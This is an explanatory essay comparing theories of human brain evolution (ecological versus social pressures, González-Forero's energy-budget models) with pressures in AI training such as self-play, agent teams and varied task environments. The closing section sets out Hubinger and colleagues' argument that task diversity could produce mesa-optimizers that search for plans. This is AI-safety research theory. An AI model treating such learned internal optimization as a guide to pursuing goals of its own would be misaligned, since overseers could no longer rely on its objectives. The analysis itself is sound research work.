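Hooper and colleagues recommend comparing individuals of the same species, which share nearly all of their evolutionary history. Benjamin Ashton and colleagues did this in 2018 with 56 wild Australian magpies from groups of 3 to 12 birds. The birds had to reach around a transparent barrier, learn which colour marked food, relearn it when the colours switched, and remember where food was. Magpies from larger groups did better, and a bird that did well on one task tended to do well on the others.

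The researchers also tested young magpies repeatedly and found that the link with group size appeared as the birds grew up. This suggests living in a large group improves cognition during a bird's lifetime, which is a different claim from the social-brain hypothesis. The two could be connected, however, because females that performed better also had greater reproductive success, so selection could favour whatever inherited traits contribute to good performance. The link with group size might also arise because rich territories support both larger groups and better-fed chicks. Researchers would have to move birds between groups to rule this out properly.

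Unlike these studies, a 2013 experiment by Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues changed brain size directly, by breeding guppies for large or small brains relative to their bodies. After two generations, the two groups differed in relative brain size by about 9%. Females from the large-brained lines were better at learning to get food by telling two symbols from four, but males were not. The large-brained lines also produced fewer young.

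This experiment gives the most direct evidence that a larger brain can improve learning, because the researchers chose which fish bred and so controlled the direction of change. But the improvement appeared in only one sex on one task, and sharper vision or greater interest in food could have contributed. DeCasien and colleagues describe other guppy experiments in which breeders selected for the size of a single brain region. That region changed within a few generations and the others did not, so evolution can improve one ability without enlarging the whole brain.

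### Do any of these tests measure planning?

An animal could pass every one of these tests without considering a sequence of future actions. It can learn a habit of going around barriers, remember a cup for half a minute, or discover by trial and error how a latch works. Waiting for a larger reward comes closest to requiring planning, but an animal may have learned to wait because it was often better off when it did.

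A stricter test would present a problem in which the best first step looks like a bad one. Suppose a monkey can go to a small patch of fruit nearby or a large one further away, and a rival group will empty the large patch if the monkey goes to the small one first. A monkey that always takes the nearest food will lose the large patch, while one that considers both orders can see that it should start there. The layout must also be unfamiliar, since otherwise the monkey could have learned the right order from experience.

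Studies of foraging routes, which gave mixed results, come closer to testing flexible planning than most of the laboratory tasks do, because an efficient route depends on the order of its stops. But an efficient route doesn't prove that an animal planned it, since the animal can find one by following familiar paths or going from each tree to the nearest one it knows.

The evidence therefore doesn't clearly favour foraging or group life as the source of planning. Varied diets predicted performance in MacLean's primates, but on tasks that require little planning. The waiting data weakly favour group life, but they cover few species and aren't corrected for shared ancestry. Magpies in larger groups learned better, while the carnivore and short-term memory studies found no clear social effect. None of this work tested whether an animal can think several moves ahead against a rival, the ability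 at the centre of Humphrey's argument, so the social explanation has no counterpart to the route studies.

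## What do mathematical models say caused brains to expand?

A correlation between fruit-eating and brain size can't show which caused the other, and researchers can't rerun human evolution with easier food or fewer rivals. The closest they can get is a mechanistic model, which describes how an animal gets energy, grows and reproduces. They let natural selection act on a simulated population, then change one condition and see what happens to the brain. Such a model can also predict the brain's mass, which researchers can compare with that of real brains. A pressure might favour larger brains and still produce one of only 0.6 kg, while the average woman's brain weighs about 1.3 kg.

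*Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) presents the best-known model and concludes that ecological problems, not social ones, drove the growth of the human brain. Other modellers have found that social life can enlarge brains, largely because they made different assumptions about how other individuals behave.

### One energy budget for the whole body

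The 2018 model follows females from birth and divides each body into brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. All three share one energy budget, the resting metabolic rate:

energy budget = K × efficiency × (body mass)^β

K and β are constants estimated from data. Efficiency is the energy a female gets from her surroundings as a share of the most she could get. Each tissue uses some of the budget to maintain itself, and the rest goes into growth. Energy used to grow brain tissue can't be used to grow anything else. Genes control how a female divides her growth energy at each age, and this division is the trait that evolves. González-Forero and Gardner searched for a division that no rare mutant could improve on by having more offspring over its lifetime.

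Part of the brain's energy goes into learning and remembering skills for getting food. The model measures skill in terabytes (TB), and an adult has about 3.1 TB per kilogram of brain. A larger brain therefore uses more energy but also brings more in. The model treats the brain's energy use and the difficulty of getting food as separate numbers, and the figure for energy use comes from measurements.

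A female gets food by meeting challenges of four types, which have rough counterparts in AI training. In an ecological challenge she works alone against nature, for example by foraging on her own. In a cooperative challenge she and a partner of the same age work together against nature. The other two types are competitive, with one individual against another or one pair against another pair. The mix of challenges stays the same throughout her life. Her success at each type depends on a simple ratio:

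share of successes = competence / (competence + difficulty)

In the model, competence rises with skill. Challenges from nature have a fixed difficulty, but the difficulty of a competitive challenge is the rivals' competence, which can evolve. This represents Humphrey's ratchet.

*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) lists the values that produce human-sized brains in a later version of the model. Competence is e^(0.6 × skill), and nature's difficulty is 1.15. A female with 2 TB of skill who forages alone has a competence of e^1.2, or 3.32, so she succeeds 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.15) = 74% of the time. For partners, González-Forero and Gardner mostly used the geometric mean of the two skills (the square root of their product). The table applies these formulas to an adult who no longer gets food from her mother.

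| Challenge | Everyone has 2 TB | Everyone has 4 TB | She has 2 TB, the others have 4 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone against nature | 74% | 91% | 74% |
| With a partner against nature | 74% | 91% | 83% |
| Alone against a rival | 50% | 50% | 23% |
| With a partner against another pair | 50% | 50% | 33% |

### Partners and rivals

The last column shows why cooperation shrinks brains in this model. Suppose everyone has 4 TB except one mutant, who grows half as much brain and has 2 TB. If she forages alone, her success rate is 74% instead of 91%, which reduces her energy budget by about 18%. If a full-sized brain uses 20% of the budget, halving it saves only 10%, which is less than she loses. With a skilled partner, her success rate is 83%, a loss of about 9%, which roughly equals what the smaller brain saves. This example covers one adult at one moment, while the full model adds up energy over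 a lifetime. But when partners are about equally skilled, a small change in one partner's skill always changes their average by half as much, so each has less reason to grow a larger brain.

González-Forero and Gardner cite naked mole rats in support. Of all mole rats, they are the most specialised cooperative breeders and have the smallest brains for their body size. Birds give less support, since Hardie and Cooney found no clear effect of cooperative breeding on brain size. Helping to raise young also differs from the cooperation in the model, and it can supply energy for a larger brain.

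Competition gives an individual a much stronger reason to grow a larger brain than nature does. A female with 2 TB wins only 23% of her contests against rivals with 4 TB, and she would more than double her energy by matching them. But once everyone has 4 TB, they each win 50% of their contests, just as they did when everyone had 2 TB, and they have to support brains twice as large. Against nature, the same change raises everyone's success rate from 74% to 91%, and the extra food helps to support the larger brain.

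This is why an arms race can collapse. As rivals become more skilled, a female gets less energy from the same investment in her brain, and eventually she has more offspring if she grows very little and reproduces early. In some runs brain size rose and fell in cycles, and in others the simulated animals stopped investing in brains altogether. The arms race fails here because the competitors run short of energy, rather than time as Humphrey had expected.

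When returns to skill diminished slowly, competition between individuals produced larger brains, but with bodies smaller than ours. Competition between groups usually shrank both brains and bodies, but bodies shrank more, so EQ rose. Researchers who compare species by relative brain size could mistake this for support for the social-brain hypothesis. But when González-Forero and Gardner added partners' skills together instead of averaging them, and returns diminished slowly, competition between groups made brains larger.

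### What the 60% means

González-Forero and Gardner then looked for the mix of challenges that best reproduced the adult brain and body sizes of modern women. The best mix was about 60% ecological, 30% cooperative and 10% competition between groups, with almost none between individuals. It gave a brain of 1.276 kg, close to the 1.31 kg they used as the observed value. The simulated females also had a childhood, an adolescence and an adulthood of roughly human length.

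These percentages describe how the simulated females get their food, not how much each type of challenge added to brain size. With ecological challenges alone, brains in the model reach the size of a Neanderthal's, which was larger than ours. Adding the social challenges in the best mix reduces brain size to the modern human value. Cooperation makes brains smaller in the model, although Discover's *Why Are Our Brains So Big, Anyway?* reported that it accounted for another 30% of the push towards larger brains.

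The close match is less impressive given that the researchers were matching only two numbers, adult brain mass and adult body mass. To do so, they could adjust three proportions (the fourth follows, since all four add up to 100%), the shape of the returns to skill and how partners' skills combine. Even with this flexibility, the model can't match every species. It fitted six species of *Homo* well but did worse with the small-brained *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis*.

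The method of choosing the other parameters may also favour ecology. Nine of them, including the energy needed for learning and the effectiveness of skill, lack precise measurements. González-Forero and Gardner chose values within plausible ranges that matched human growth well when all challenges were ecological, then kept them fixed while adding social challenges. If they had chosen the values with some competition in the model, the best mix might have been different. They also discarded runs that never settled on a stable answer, which excluded some mixes that produced arms races.

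For these reasons, the 60% figure is much less certain than the conclusion that cooperation reduces the need for a large brain. That conclusion follows directly from the assumption that one partner can use another's skill, and it would hold for many other parameter values.

### Why learning has to keep paying off

In this model, a difficult ecology produces a modern human brain only if the benefit of additional skill diminishes slowly. With the human parameter values, the first terabyte of skill raises a lone forager's success rate by about 15 percentage points, the second by 13, the third by 10 and the fourth by 7. If most of the benefit came from the first small amount of skill, there would be little reason to keep learning and maintain the brain tissue that learning requires. When returns diminish that quickly, ecological challenges alone produce brains only about as large as those of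 late *Homo erectus*.

González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could keep returns from falling quickly. A young forager who can learn from others can keep improving after she might have run out of useful things to discover on her own. This would combine the ecological-intelligence and cultural-intelligence hypotheses, since foragers would need large brains to solve the problem of getting food and would learn many of the solutions from other people. But the model doesn't include teaching, copying or shared knowledge, so culture is only one possible explanation for the shape of its returns curve.

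Some independent evidence supports this interpretation. The model matches brain sizes only with a switch to slowly diminishing returns after *Homo erectus* and before *Homo heidelbergensis*. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) notes that stone tools suggest cumulative culture, in which each generation builds on the last one's knowledge, arose at about that time. The agreement is encouraging because the researchers did not use the tools to set the curve, but it involves only one rough date.

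### What the critics say is missing

David Geary of the University of Missouri thought the researchers were on the right track but doubted that the model had captured how hard it is to live in a group. He called their conclusion "likely premature", as The Scientist reported.

Making rivals harder to beat would not answer Geary's objection, because in the model tougher competition tends to leave less energy for brains. The more serious problem is that the model reduces social life to contests of the same general skill used to find food, with at most one partner and two rivals. Nobody has to remember who helped whom, repair a friendship or work out what someone else intends. The model leaves out the task Dunbar considers central, holding a group together. González-Forero acknowledges that the model doesn't explicitly include managing relationships, but replies that it produces human-sized brains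 anyway. Relationships may still have mattered in human evolution even though the simulation didn't need them.

Dean Falk, who studies brain evolution at Florida State University, pointed out that the model also leaves out language. In *Sizing up human brain evolution*, a commentary published alongside the paper, McElreath (2018) asked why the human brain grows so early and so fast that it delays the growth of the body. According to Discover, he also objected that the study had not considered the cultural-intelligence hypothesis. Both criticisms seem right, since the model's key condition for a modern human brain is one that its creators attribute to culture, which they did not model.

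The mix of challenges also lacks direct evidence. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles know of no data on what share of their time Neanderthals or modern humans spent solving problems cooperatively. In the best-fitting scenarios, the share is 40% for modern humans and 20% for Neanderthals. Early hominins (members of the human lineage) in these scenarios get most of their food through cooperation and later ones work more on their own, which is hard to reconcile with what researchers know about chimpanzees.

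### Brain size as a by-product

The 2018 paper calculated only the endpoint of evolution. González-Forero's 2024 version follows the path step by step, starting from animals with brains and bodies like those of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans. When the challenges change to the human mix and returns to skill change to diminishing slowly, adult brain size evolves from about 0.6 kg to 1.3 kg.

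This version also makes it possible to calculate which traits selection acts on directly. There turned out to be only one, the number of ovarian follicles that are about to release an egg. In the model, fertility is proportional to this number and the chance of surviving each year is constant. Brain size therefore evolves only if mutations that change it also change follicle numbers:

change in brain size ∝ sum over all ages of (link between brain size and follicles at that age × selection on follicles at that age)

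The link is a genetic covariance, which is positive if mutations that enlarge the brain also tend to raise the follicle count. Early in the simulated expansion, a larger brain at age 20 goes with fewer follicles at age 6 but more at age 30. To see how these effects combine, suppose the link is −1 at the younger age and +3 at the older one. Selection is weaker later in life, so give it a strength of 1 at the younger age and 0.5 at the older. The sum is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, and the brain grows. (These four numbers are invented, but the signs match the model.)

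González-Forero and Gómez-Robles therefore describe the human brain size in the model as a by-product of selection on fertility. They call it a "spandrel", a term Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin borrowed from architecture for features that result from something else.

This changes the mechanism in the 2018 account but not the causes. More ecological challenges and slowly diminishing returns still make the brain larger, cooperation still makes it smaller, and the mix of challenges that best fits humans is the same. In the later papers, ecology and culture change how the body develops, so that mutations for a larger brain also tend to raise fertility later in life. Selection for fertility then enlarges the brain as well. The 2018 paper could be read as showing instead that a hard ecology makes selection favour larger brains directly.

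The by-product result follows from the model's definition of fitness, in which the brain affects neither survival nor fertility directly. Selection therefore cannot act on the brain directly, which González-Forero and Gómez-Robles concede is "perhaps trivial in hindsight". By the same reasoning, a hawk's eyesight would be a by-product if it only helped the hawk catch food to turn into eggs, though biologists would normally say that selection had favoured good eyesight. The simulated brain is useful in the same way, because it stores the skills that bring in energy for reproduction.

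González-Forero and Gómez-Robles also calculated total selection, which includes a trait's indirect effects on fitness. Early in the expansion, a larger brain usually raised fitness overall. By the end, a slightly smaller brain would have increased fitness, but it did not evolve. In the model, genes affect brain size only through how the body divides its energy, so evolution can't change the brain without affecting other tissues.

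Even in the model, the human mix of challenges (60/30/0/10) is not sufficient to produce a human brain, because the result also depends on the ancestor's body size. With this mix, ancestors with large enough bodies evolved human-sized brains, while some small-bodied ancestors lost their brains almost entirely. Ancestors that faced only ecological challenges did not need large bodies first.

### Comparing the model with fossils

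Fossils provide a harder test than adult size alone because they show roughly when brains expanded. The simulated path to modern humans takes about 250 steps. If each step lasts 11,500 years, a figure González-Forero and Gómez-Robles use only as an illustration, the path takes about 2.9 million years, close to the age of the genus *Homo*.

The simulated paths for other species fit less well. The simulated brains of *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals reach their final size in about the first 1.1 million years, much earlier than in the fossil record. The simulated brain of *Homo habilis* swings between 400 g and almost 1,000 g before it settles. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles attribute part of this to the model changing conditions all at once, while real environments and habits probably changed more gradually.

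In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Puschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analysed about seven million years of hominin evolution. They found that relative brain size increased within individual species, and did so faster in more recent ones. Most of the simulated paths instead rise rapidly and then plateau for a long time. A version in which conditions change gradually might fit better, but researchers would then need evidence about when those conditions changed.

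González-Forero and Gómez-Robles also cite genetic evidence for the link with fertility, including a large overlap between the genes active in the brain and in the testis. This is weak support because, in the model, mutations that enlarge the brain must also increase female fertility later in life. Two organs can use many of the same genes even if those mutations don't affect female fertility.

### Models in which social life enlarges brains

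An earlier model of a Machiavellian arms race, in Sergey Gavrilets and Aaron Vose's *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (2006), did produce larger brains. In this model, males compete for mates using strategies that they invent or learn from others. Genes control how well a male learns and how many strategies his brain can hold, but a larger brain lowers his chance of survival. For a long time, new strategies do not spread because other males can't learn them. Once learning improves enough, strategies and brain capacity increase together in a runaway process until the disadvantages of a large brain stop it. Large cognitive gains could evolve in the model in 10,000 to 20,000 generations.

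Gavrilets and Vose's arms race can keep going because males compete for mates, not food. A male who loses has fewer offspring, but the contest doesn't use up the energy that he and his rivals need to grow their brains. González-Forero and Gardner made rivals compete for that energy, and they simulated only females, which left out competition between males. Their result is therefore evidence against an arms race over food, but not against every Machiavellian explanation. Dunbar and Shultz report that primates with a relatively large neocortex deceive one another more often, which is some comparative evidence for the Machiavellian account. But Gavrilets and Vose did not measure brain size in kilograms or include the measured energy use of brain tissue, so their model can't show whether the race would end at a human-sized brain.

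Their model is also partly cultural, because the strategies spread by learning. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* uses the model to illustrate that almost any skill could start a runaway process if it is mentally demanding, has to be learned accurately from others and brings more offspring. Such a skill might be a better way to open nuts or to outwit a rival.

*Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (McNally, Brown and Jackson, 2012) found that cooperation can favour intelligence, the opposite of the 2018 result. In its simulation, a population of small artificial neural networks repeatedly played cooperation games. The networks evolved through mutation and selection rather than gradient descent, and larger networks received a fitness penalty.

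One of the games was the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift and each can shovel or stay in the car. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* gives the general payoffs. Suppose that getting home is worth 10 points and clearing the snow takes away 6 points. If both drivers shovel, they share the work and get 7 each. If only one shovels, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 10. If neither does, both get nothing. So each driver's best choice is the opposite of the other's. In the second game, the prisoner's dilemma, a player does better in a single round by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other player does. When the same players meet repeatedly, they can gain by remembering the last round and responding to it.

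McNally and colleagues found that selection favoured more complex networks in these games, and that intelligent strategies created further selection for intelligence. In González-Forero and Gardner's 2018 model, cooperation instead shrinks brains, because a skilled partner keeps helping however little the other contributes. In McNally's games, a partner can stop cooperating, so each player has to decide when to cooperate. If partners in the 2018 model could refuse to work with unskilled individuals, relying on someone else's brain would be less attractive, and cooperation might no longer shrink brains.

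These models don't show that ecological or social pressure produces planning. In the 2018 model, a larger brain only stores more skill. McNally's networks could do well by reacting to earlier payoffs, without considering future moves. The models' results about the value of extra brain tissue would be the same whether that tissue held memorised routines or a general ability to search for solutions.

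In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues modelled learning directly. Individuals in the model learn by themselves or from others. Knowledge helps them survive, but holding more of it requires a larger brain, which in itself makes survival harder. Knowledge also allows larger groups to survive, and larger groups contain more individuals to learn from. When individuals copy accurately enough, brain size, group size and knowledge can increase together in a runaway process. The model also allows for large-brained solitary animals, a possibility that Basava and colleagues later tested in cephalopods.

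Muthukrishna's model relies on the assumption that individuals must store other people's knowledge in their own brains before they can use it. In the 2018 model, a female can rely on a skilled companion's brain in place of some of her own, whereas in Muthukrishna's the companion gives her more knowledge to store. Real companions can do both, since an apprentice hunter eats what the expert catches while learning to hunt. Muthukrishna's model also offers an alternative explanation for Dunbar's correlation between group size and the neocortex. Accumulated knowledge could lead to both larger groups and larger brains, even if managing relationships never required a larger brain.

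To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to model them with the same energy accounting and compare the results with the same data on brain and body growth. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles propose this but have so far examined only their own model. A full comparison could require hundreds of thousands of runs, which would have taken around 800 years with the 2018 method, at about three days per run. A run now takes about four minutes, and González-Forero estimates that the work could take months. The most useful additions to the models would be partners who can refuse to cooperate, males who compete for mates, and knowledge that individuals have to learn from one another.

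## What in AI training corresponds to foraging and to group living?

González-Forero and Gardner describe four types of challenge: "me versus nature", "us versus nature", "me versus you" and "us versus them". These carry over to neural networks fairly easily, because they depend only on who works with or against whom. An AI agent, meaning a network that acts and receives rewards for the results, can face any of the four in training.

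NetHack, a video game that generates a new dungeon each time it is played, is an example of "me versus nature". A single player explores the dungeon and encounters hundreds of kinds of enemies and items. The enemies follow fixed rules and never learn from the player, so they are part of the environment.

*Massively Multiagent Minigames for Training Generalist Agents* (Choe, Sullivan and Suárez, 2024) describes examples of both kinds of competition. In the game Survival, 128 agents start around the edge of a map and earn a reward for every moment they stay alive. They train by self-play, which includes playing against earlier versions of the same network. In Team Battle, 16 teams of eight agents compete to be the last team standing.

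*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model to work in teams. In the model's Agent Team mode, a lead agent creates teammates, gives them parts of a programming job and exchanges messages with them while they all edit the same code. This corresponds to "us versus nature" because the agents work together on difficult software, with no opposing team.

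The table extends the comparison to food, culture and energy. The last column cites a source for each pairing that researchers have proposed and marks the rest as inferences.

| In animals | In AI training | Example | Basis for the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging alone ("me versus nature") | Single-agent tasks | NetHack | Inference |
| Foraging with a partner ("us versus nature") | Cooperative teams | Agent Team mode | Inference |
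| Outwitting a rival ("me versus you") | Self-play | Survival | Inference |
| Conflict between groups ("us versus them") | Team against team | Team Battle | Inference |
| Patchy or seasonal food | Varied tasks that the agent sees only in part | A new dungeon in every game | Inference, in line with a conjecture by Hubinger and colleagues |
| Culture | Pretraining on human text | Web pages, papers, code | Inference |
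| Energy to grow and run a brain | Compute budgets and penalties on complexity | A penalty for long reasoning | Inference |
| Number of neurons | Number of parameters | One model in several sizes | González-Forero and Gómez-Robles |
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Any training run | Hubinger and colleagues |

### Patchy food and varied tasks

Milton's spider monkeys can't see which distant trees have ripe fruit, and the trees in fruit change with the season. A training task is similar if the agent sees only part of its surroundings and their layout or contents keep changing. In Choe and colleagues' games that include foraging, agents see only what is near them, and a patch of vegetation takes time to grow back after being eaten, so an agent that returns too soon finds nothing. Some programming tasks are similar because an agent looking for a bug sees only the files it opens and has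 to decide where to look next.

The number of tasks is a poor measure of their variety. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes training six language models partly on solutions to about 250 million maths problems. Computer programs generated over 80% of the problems from templates or rules, and the team thought the collection could be much more diverse. The researchers selected 8.1 million problems with especially long solutions, and more than half of these were about whether a large number is prime. Counting tasks may therefore mislead AI researchers, just as counting group members has misled biologists.

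### Culture and human text

A large language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Pretraining is the closest counterpart to culture, because it gives the model knowledge that many people have built up over time. Like the learners in Muthukrishna's model of cultural brains, a language model has to store what it learns from others, which it does in its parameters.

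Human text contains social information too. Working out what each side wants helps a model predict the next line of a negotiation. But the people who wrote the text don't change their behaviour in response to the model, so pretraining can't start an arms race.

Learning from text also makes planning harder to explain. Just as Teleki fished for termites best when he copied a chimpanzee, a language model might write a good plan by imitating written plans, without comparing possible actions. The *K2-Horizon* researchers thought that web text rarely shows behaviour such as planning under constraints, so they had another model write 290 million documents that do, totalling about 898 billion tokens. If a model trained on these documents writes sensible plans, the examples may explain those plans better than any pressure from tasks or other agents.

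### Energy and compute

The energy an animal uses to grow and run its brain corresponds to the computing power used to train and run a network. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a South Korean model with 688 billion parameters under a fixed compute budget. Its developers used scaling laws, which predict a network's performance from its size and the amount of training data, and trained it on about 8.5 trillion tokens, fewer than they used for their previous model.

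DeepSeek puts a price on running the network as well. During reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, it subtracts a penalty for long reasoning:

penalty = k × (reasoning tokens / reference length), up to a maximum

Each request includes an effort level from 1 to 100, and k falls exponentially as the effort level rises. As an invented example, suppose the reference length is 10,000 tokens and k is 0.2 at low effort. A 5,000-token answer then loses 0.1 points of reward, while a 20,000-token answer loses 0.4. If k falls to 0.05 at high effort, the longer answer loses only 0.1. Extra reasoning therefore has to earn enough reward to offset the length penalty, much as extra brain tissue has to bring enough benefit to offset the energy it uses. In DeepSeek's tests, raising the effort level from 25 to 100 increased the average score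 on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used roughly 2.5 times as many tokens.

A penalty on complexity instead affects which solutions the network stores. DeepSeek uses weight decay, a common method that keeps pulling parameters towards zero, so they stay large only if this improves predictions enough. This roughly favours simpler solutions. If a network has to handle many varied tasks, a general search procedure could be simpler than a long list of stored responses, so weight decay might favour planning. A penalty on reasoning length could do the opposite, at least for plans that the model writes out step by step.

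### Where the comparison fails

The largest mismatch is that a training run doesn't normally change a network's size. The *K2-Horizon* models range from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters because the team chose those sizes. A training run therefore can't reproduce the finding that fruit-eaters have larger brains than leaf-eaters. The closest equivalent would be to train networks of the same size on different tasks and look for planning inside them.

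Models grow from one generation to the next. DeepSeek's Flash model grew from 284 billion parameters in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) to 552 billion three months later, not counting a separate memory module. But engineers chose to make it larger, and a new model may inherit little from the old one. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that only about 2.3% of the model's parameters were copied from the previous version.

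A skilled forager in González-Forero and Gardner's model can get the energy for a larger brain, but a network doesn't get more computing power during its training run by solving more tasks.

In the same model, relying on a more skilled partner shrinks brains. AI teammates can rely on a more skilled partner if each has its own parameters, but not if they are all copies of one network. *AgentJet* (2026) presents software that supports both arrangements. Its developers used it to train language models on Werewolves, a game in which players try to identify the hidden werewolves among them.

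### Can researchers separate the two pressures?

In theory, AI researchers can vary tasks and companions independently, which biologists can't do with wild monkeys. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025), a survey, treats the number of agents and the complexity of the environment as things that can be increased separately. Choe and colleagues built games in which researchers can switch food or combat on and off. The same network's teams spread out in a game with foraging and stayed close together in one without it.

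Choe and colleagues attribute this to the need for food, but the two games differed in other ways. The game without foraging had teams of 16 instead of eight, computer-controlled attackers, and a deadly fog that pushed everyone towards the centre of the map. Any of these could have made teams bunch together.

Adding other agents to training also adds new tasks. If a rival changes tactics, an agent faces a different problem in the next game even on the same map, which is why some researchers expect other agents to provide an endless curriculum. An experiment that adds rivals to a fixed task therefore increases both variety and social interaction. To separate their effects, researchers would need a control group of agents that face equally varied tasks alone.

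Single-agent training can also include something like Humphrey's ratchet, in which problems get harder as the learner improves. In *SWE-Universe* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen researchers describe removing programming tasks that were too easy or too hard for the model they were about to train. DeepSeek trains its model to construct new tasks and rewards it for making them difficult and free of errors. Several agents then attempt each programming task, and another adjusts any part that is too easy or too hard. The agents that set the tasks can keep making them harder without the model in training ever having to compete with them, so rising difficulty in AI training is not by itself a sign of social pressure.

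### Size as a by-product

If brain size is a by-product, as in González-Forero's later model, the pressure that best predicts brain size might not be the one that selected for planning.

The same could be true of AI. A company might build a larger network to store more facts, while any ability to plan comes from the programming tasks the network trains on. DeepSeek's figures suggest that the benefits of size are uneven. After pretraining alone, V4-Pro answered 55% of questions correctly on a test of factual recall, against 42% for V4.1-Flash, which has about a third as many parameters. But the smaller model did slightly better on two programming tests. This isn't a clean comparison, because DeepSeek had also changed the network's design and improved the training data.

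AI researchers can address this problem better than biologists, who can't raise primate species with different brain sizes on identical experience. The K2-Horizon team trained four of its models, with between 3.7 billion and 36 billion parameters, on the same 22 trillion tokens, so differences between them after pretraining can't be due to different text.

### What large models train on

Most of the training data for current large models is still text. DeepSeek trained its V4 model on more than 32 trillion tokens, including web pages, code, mathematics and long documents such as scientific papers. It also added more multilingual data to capture less common knowledge from different cultures. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens of text and images.

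A growing part of this text comes from other models. About 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's pretraining tokens are synthetic. The team did not check most of them for correctness, arguing that a solution with a wrong answer can still contain thousands of tokens of valid reasoning. DeepSeek is more cautious and removes weaker models' output when it adds little new information. If models keep learning from one another, it matters which approach is right, because in Muthukrishna's model knowledge builds up only if individuals copy accurately enough.

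Some synthetic text looks social but contains little interaction. The K2-Horizon team produced 8.1 million conversations in which one copy of a model tutored another on a maths problem. In the median conversation, the student answered only once, because the teacher accepted the first attempt.

After pretraining, laboratories train models with reinforcement learning in large sets of task environments. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training a programming agent in about 120,000 such environments. The agent also improved at mathematics and general reasoning, which could reflect better planning or useful habits such as checking its work. In SWE-Universe, the reward depends on whether a program passes a test. DeepSeek runs millions of isolated computer environments at once, many for programming or simulated office software.

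DeepSeek says it introduced no new training algorithm after pretraining, and credits essentially all of the gains at that stage to the scale, diversity and verifiability of its data and environments. This supports the view that environments matter, but it doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effects of more tasks or more reliable rewards. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) further distinguishes variety in problems, settings and harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools).

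Training with other agents is newer and mostly cooperative. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot describes training an orchestrator, an agent that splits a job into parts and gives them to subagents. According to Kimi's announcement, it can direct up to 100 subagents over as many as 1,500 steps. During training, the reward is

reward = task result + a × (reward for creating subagents) + b × (share of subtasks finished)

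The second term discourages the orchestrator from doing everything itself, and the third discourages it from creating subagents that achieve nothing. Moonshot gradually reduces a and b to zero, so by the end of training the reward depends only on the task result.

Moonshot also limits how many steps a job may take, and only the slowest subagent in each group counts toward the limit. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which then need 4, 6 and 20 steps, that stage counts as 21 steps. If it divides the same work evenly, each subagent needs 10 steps and the stage counts as 11. To meet a tight limit, the orchestrator therefore needs some judgement about how long each part will take.

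However, the subagents' parameters stay frozen during this training, and Moonshot treats their answers as observations from the environment. This still counts as multi-agent training, because the outcome depends on what the subagents do. But the pressure on the orchestrator is closer to that of foraging than to that of group living. The orchestrator may benefit from learning what the subagents can do, but they never adapt in return.

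*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a May 2026 survey, found that Kimi K2.5 was the only publicly documented industrial system in its sample whose developers disclosed training an orchestrator this way. The survey also covers parallel agents in OpenAI's Codex, but as a product rather than as evidence of how OpenAI trains them.

DeepSeek has since reported preliminary training for its Agent Team mode. The training rewards task success, delegation and communication, and penalizes slow coordination. On a set of 172 programming tasks with an eight-hour limit, teams almost fully succeeded in 30% of attempts, compared with 20% for single agents. The advantage may come from doing more work in parallel, so it doesn't show that training with teammates made any individual agent better at planning.

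The other agents in these companies' accounts are teammates, subagents and simulated users, not rivals that learn. Some research projects, such as the Werewolves experiments, do train language models competitively. But if one of these commercial models plans internally, an arms race like Humphrey's is an unlikely explanation, unless its developers used undisclosed competitive training.

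## Does training on many different tasks produce learned optimization?

If an arms race is an unlikely source of planning in commercial models, the variety of their training tasks is an obvious alternative. Hubinger and colleagues made the main theoretical argument for this idea in 2019. They gave no examples because they expected mesa-optimizers to appear mainly in more advanced systems than those of the time. Researchers have since run many experiments on task diversity, but most test whether a network can learn from examples in its prompt, not whether it searches through possible plans.

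### The argument for search

Doing a task well requires ruling out the many ways of doing it badly. Hubinger and colleagues measure this work in bits of "optimization power", where each halving of the remaining candidates is one bit. Narrowing 1,024 possible policies (rules for choosing actions) to one takes 10 bits. Gradient descent can do this work during training by building useful rules of thumb into the network, or the trained network can do it later by searching for a good action when given a task.

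Tic-tac-toe doesn't require search because a few simple rules are enough for perfect play. Chess has far too many positions for such rules to be enough. The best chess programs in 2019 combined learned rules of thumb with a hand-written tree search. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to play equally well without the hand-written search would plausibly have to learn something like that search.

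Search has an advantage when tasks vary because it only has to deal with the task at hand, while training has to prepare the network for every task it might meet. Hubinger and colleagues express this in a toy model. Suppose there are N kinds of task, each of which needs a completely different policy, and training supplies P bits of optimization power in total. Finding a network that can apply x bits of its own to any task uses up f(x) of those bits. The rest goes into heuristics and has to be divided among the N kinds of task, so

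optimization per task = (P − f(x)) / N + x

In the model, training finds the x that maximizes this total, with f(x) no greater than P. For example, P could be 100 and f(x) could be x².

| Kinds of task (N) | Best x | Bits per task with search | Bits per task with heuristics alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 100.25 | 100 |
| 4 | 2 | 26 | 25 |
| 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
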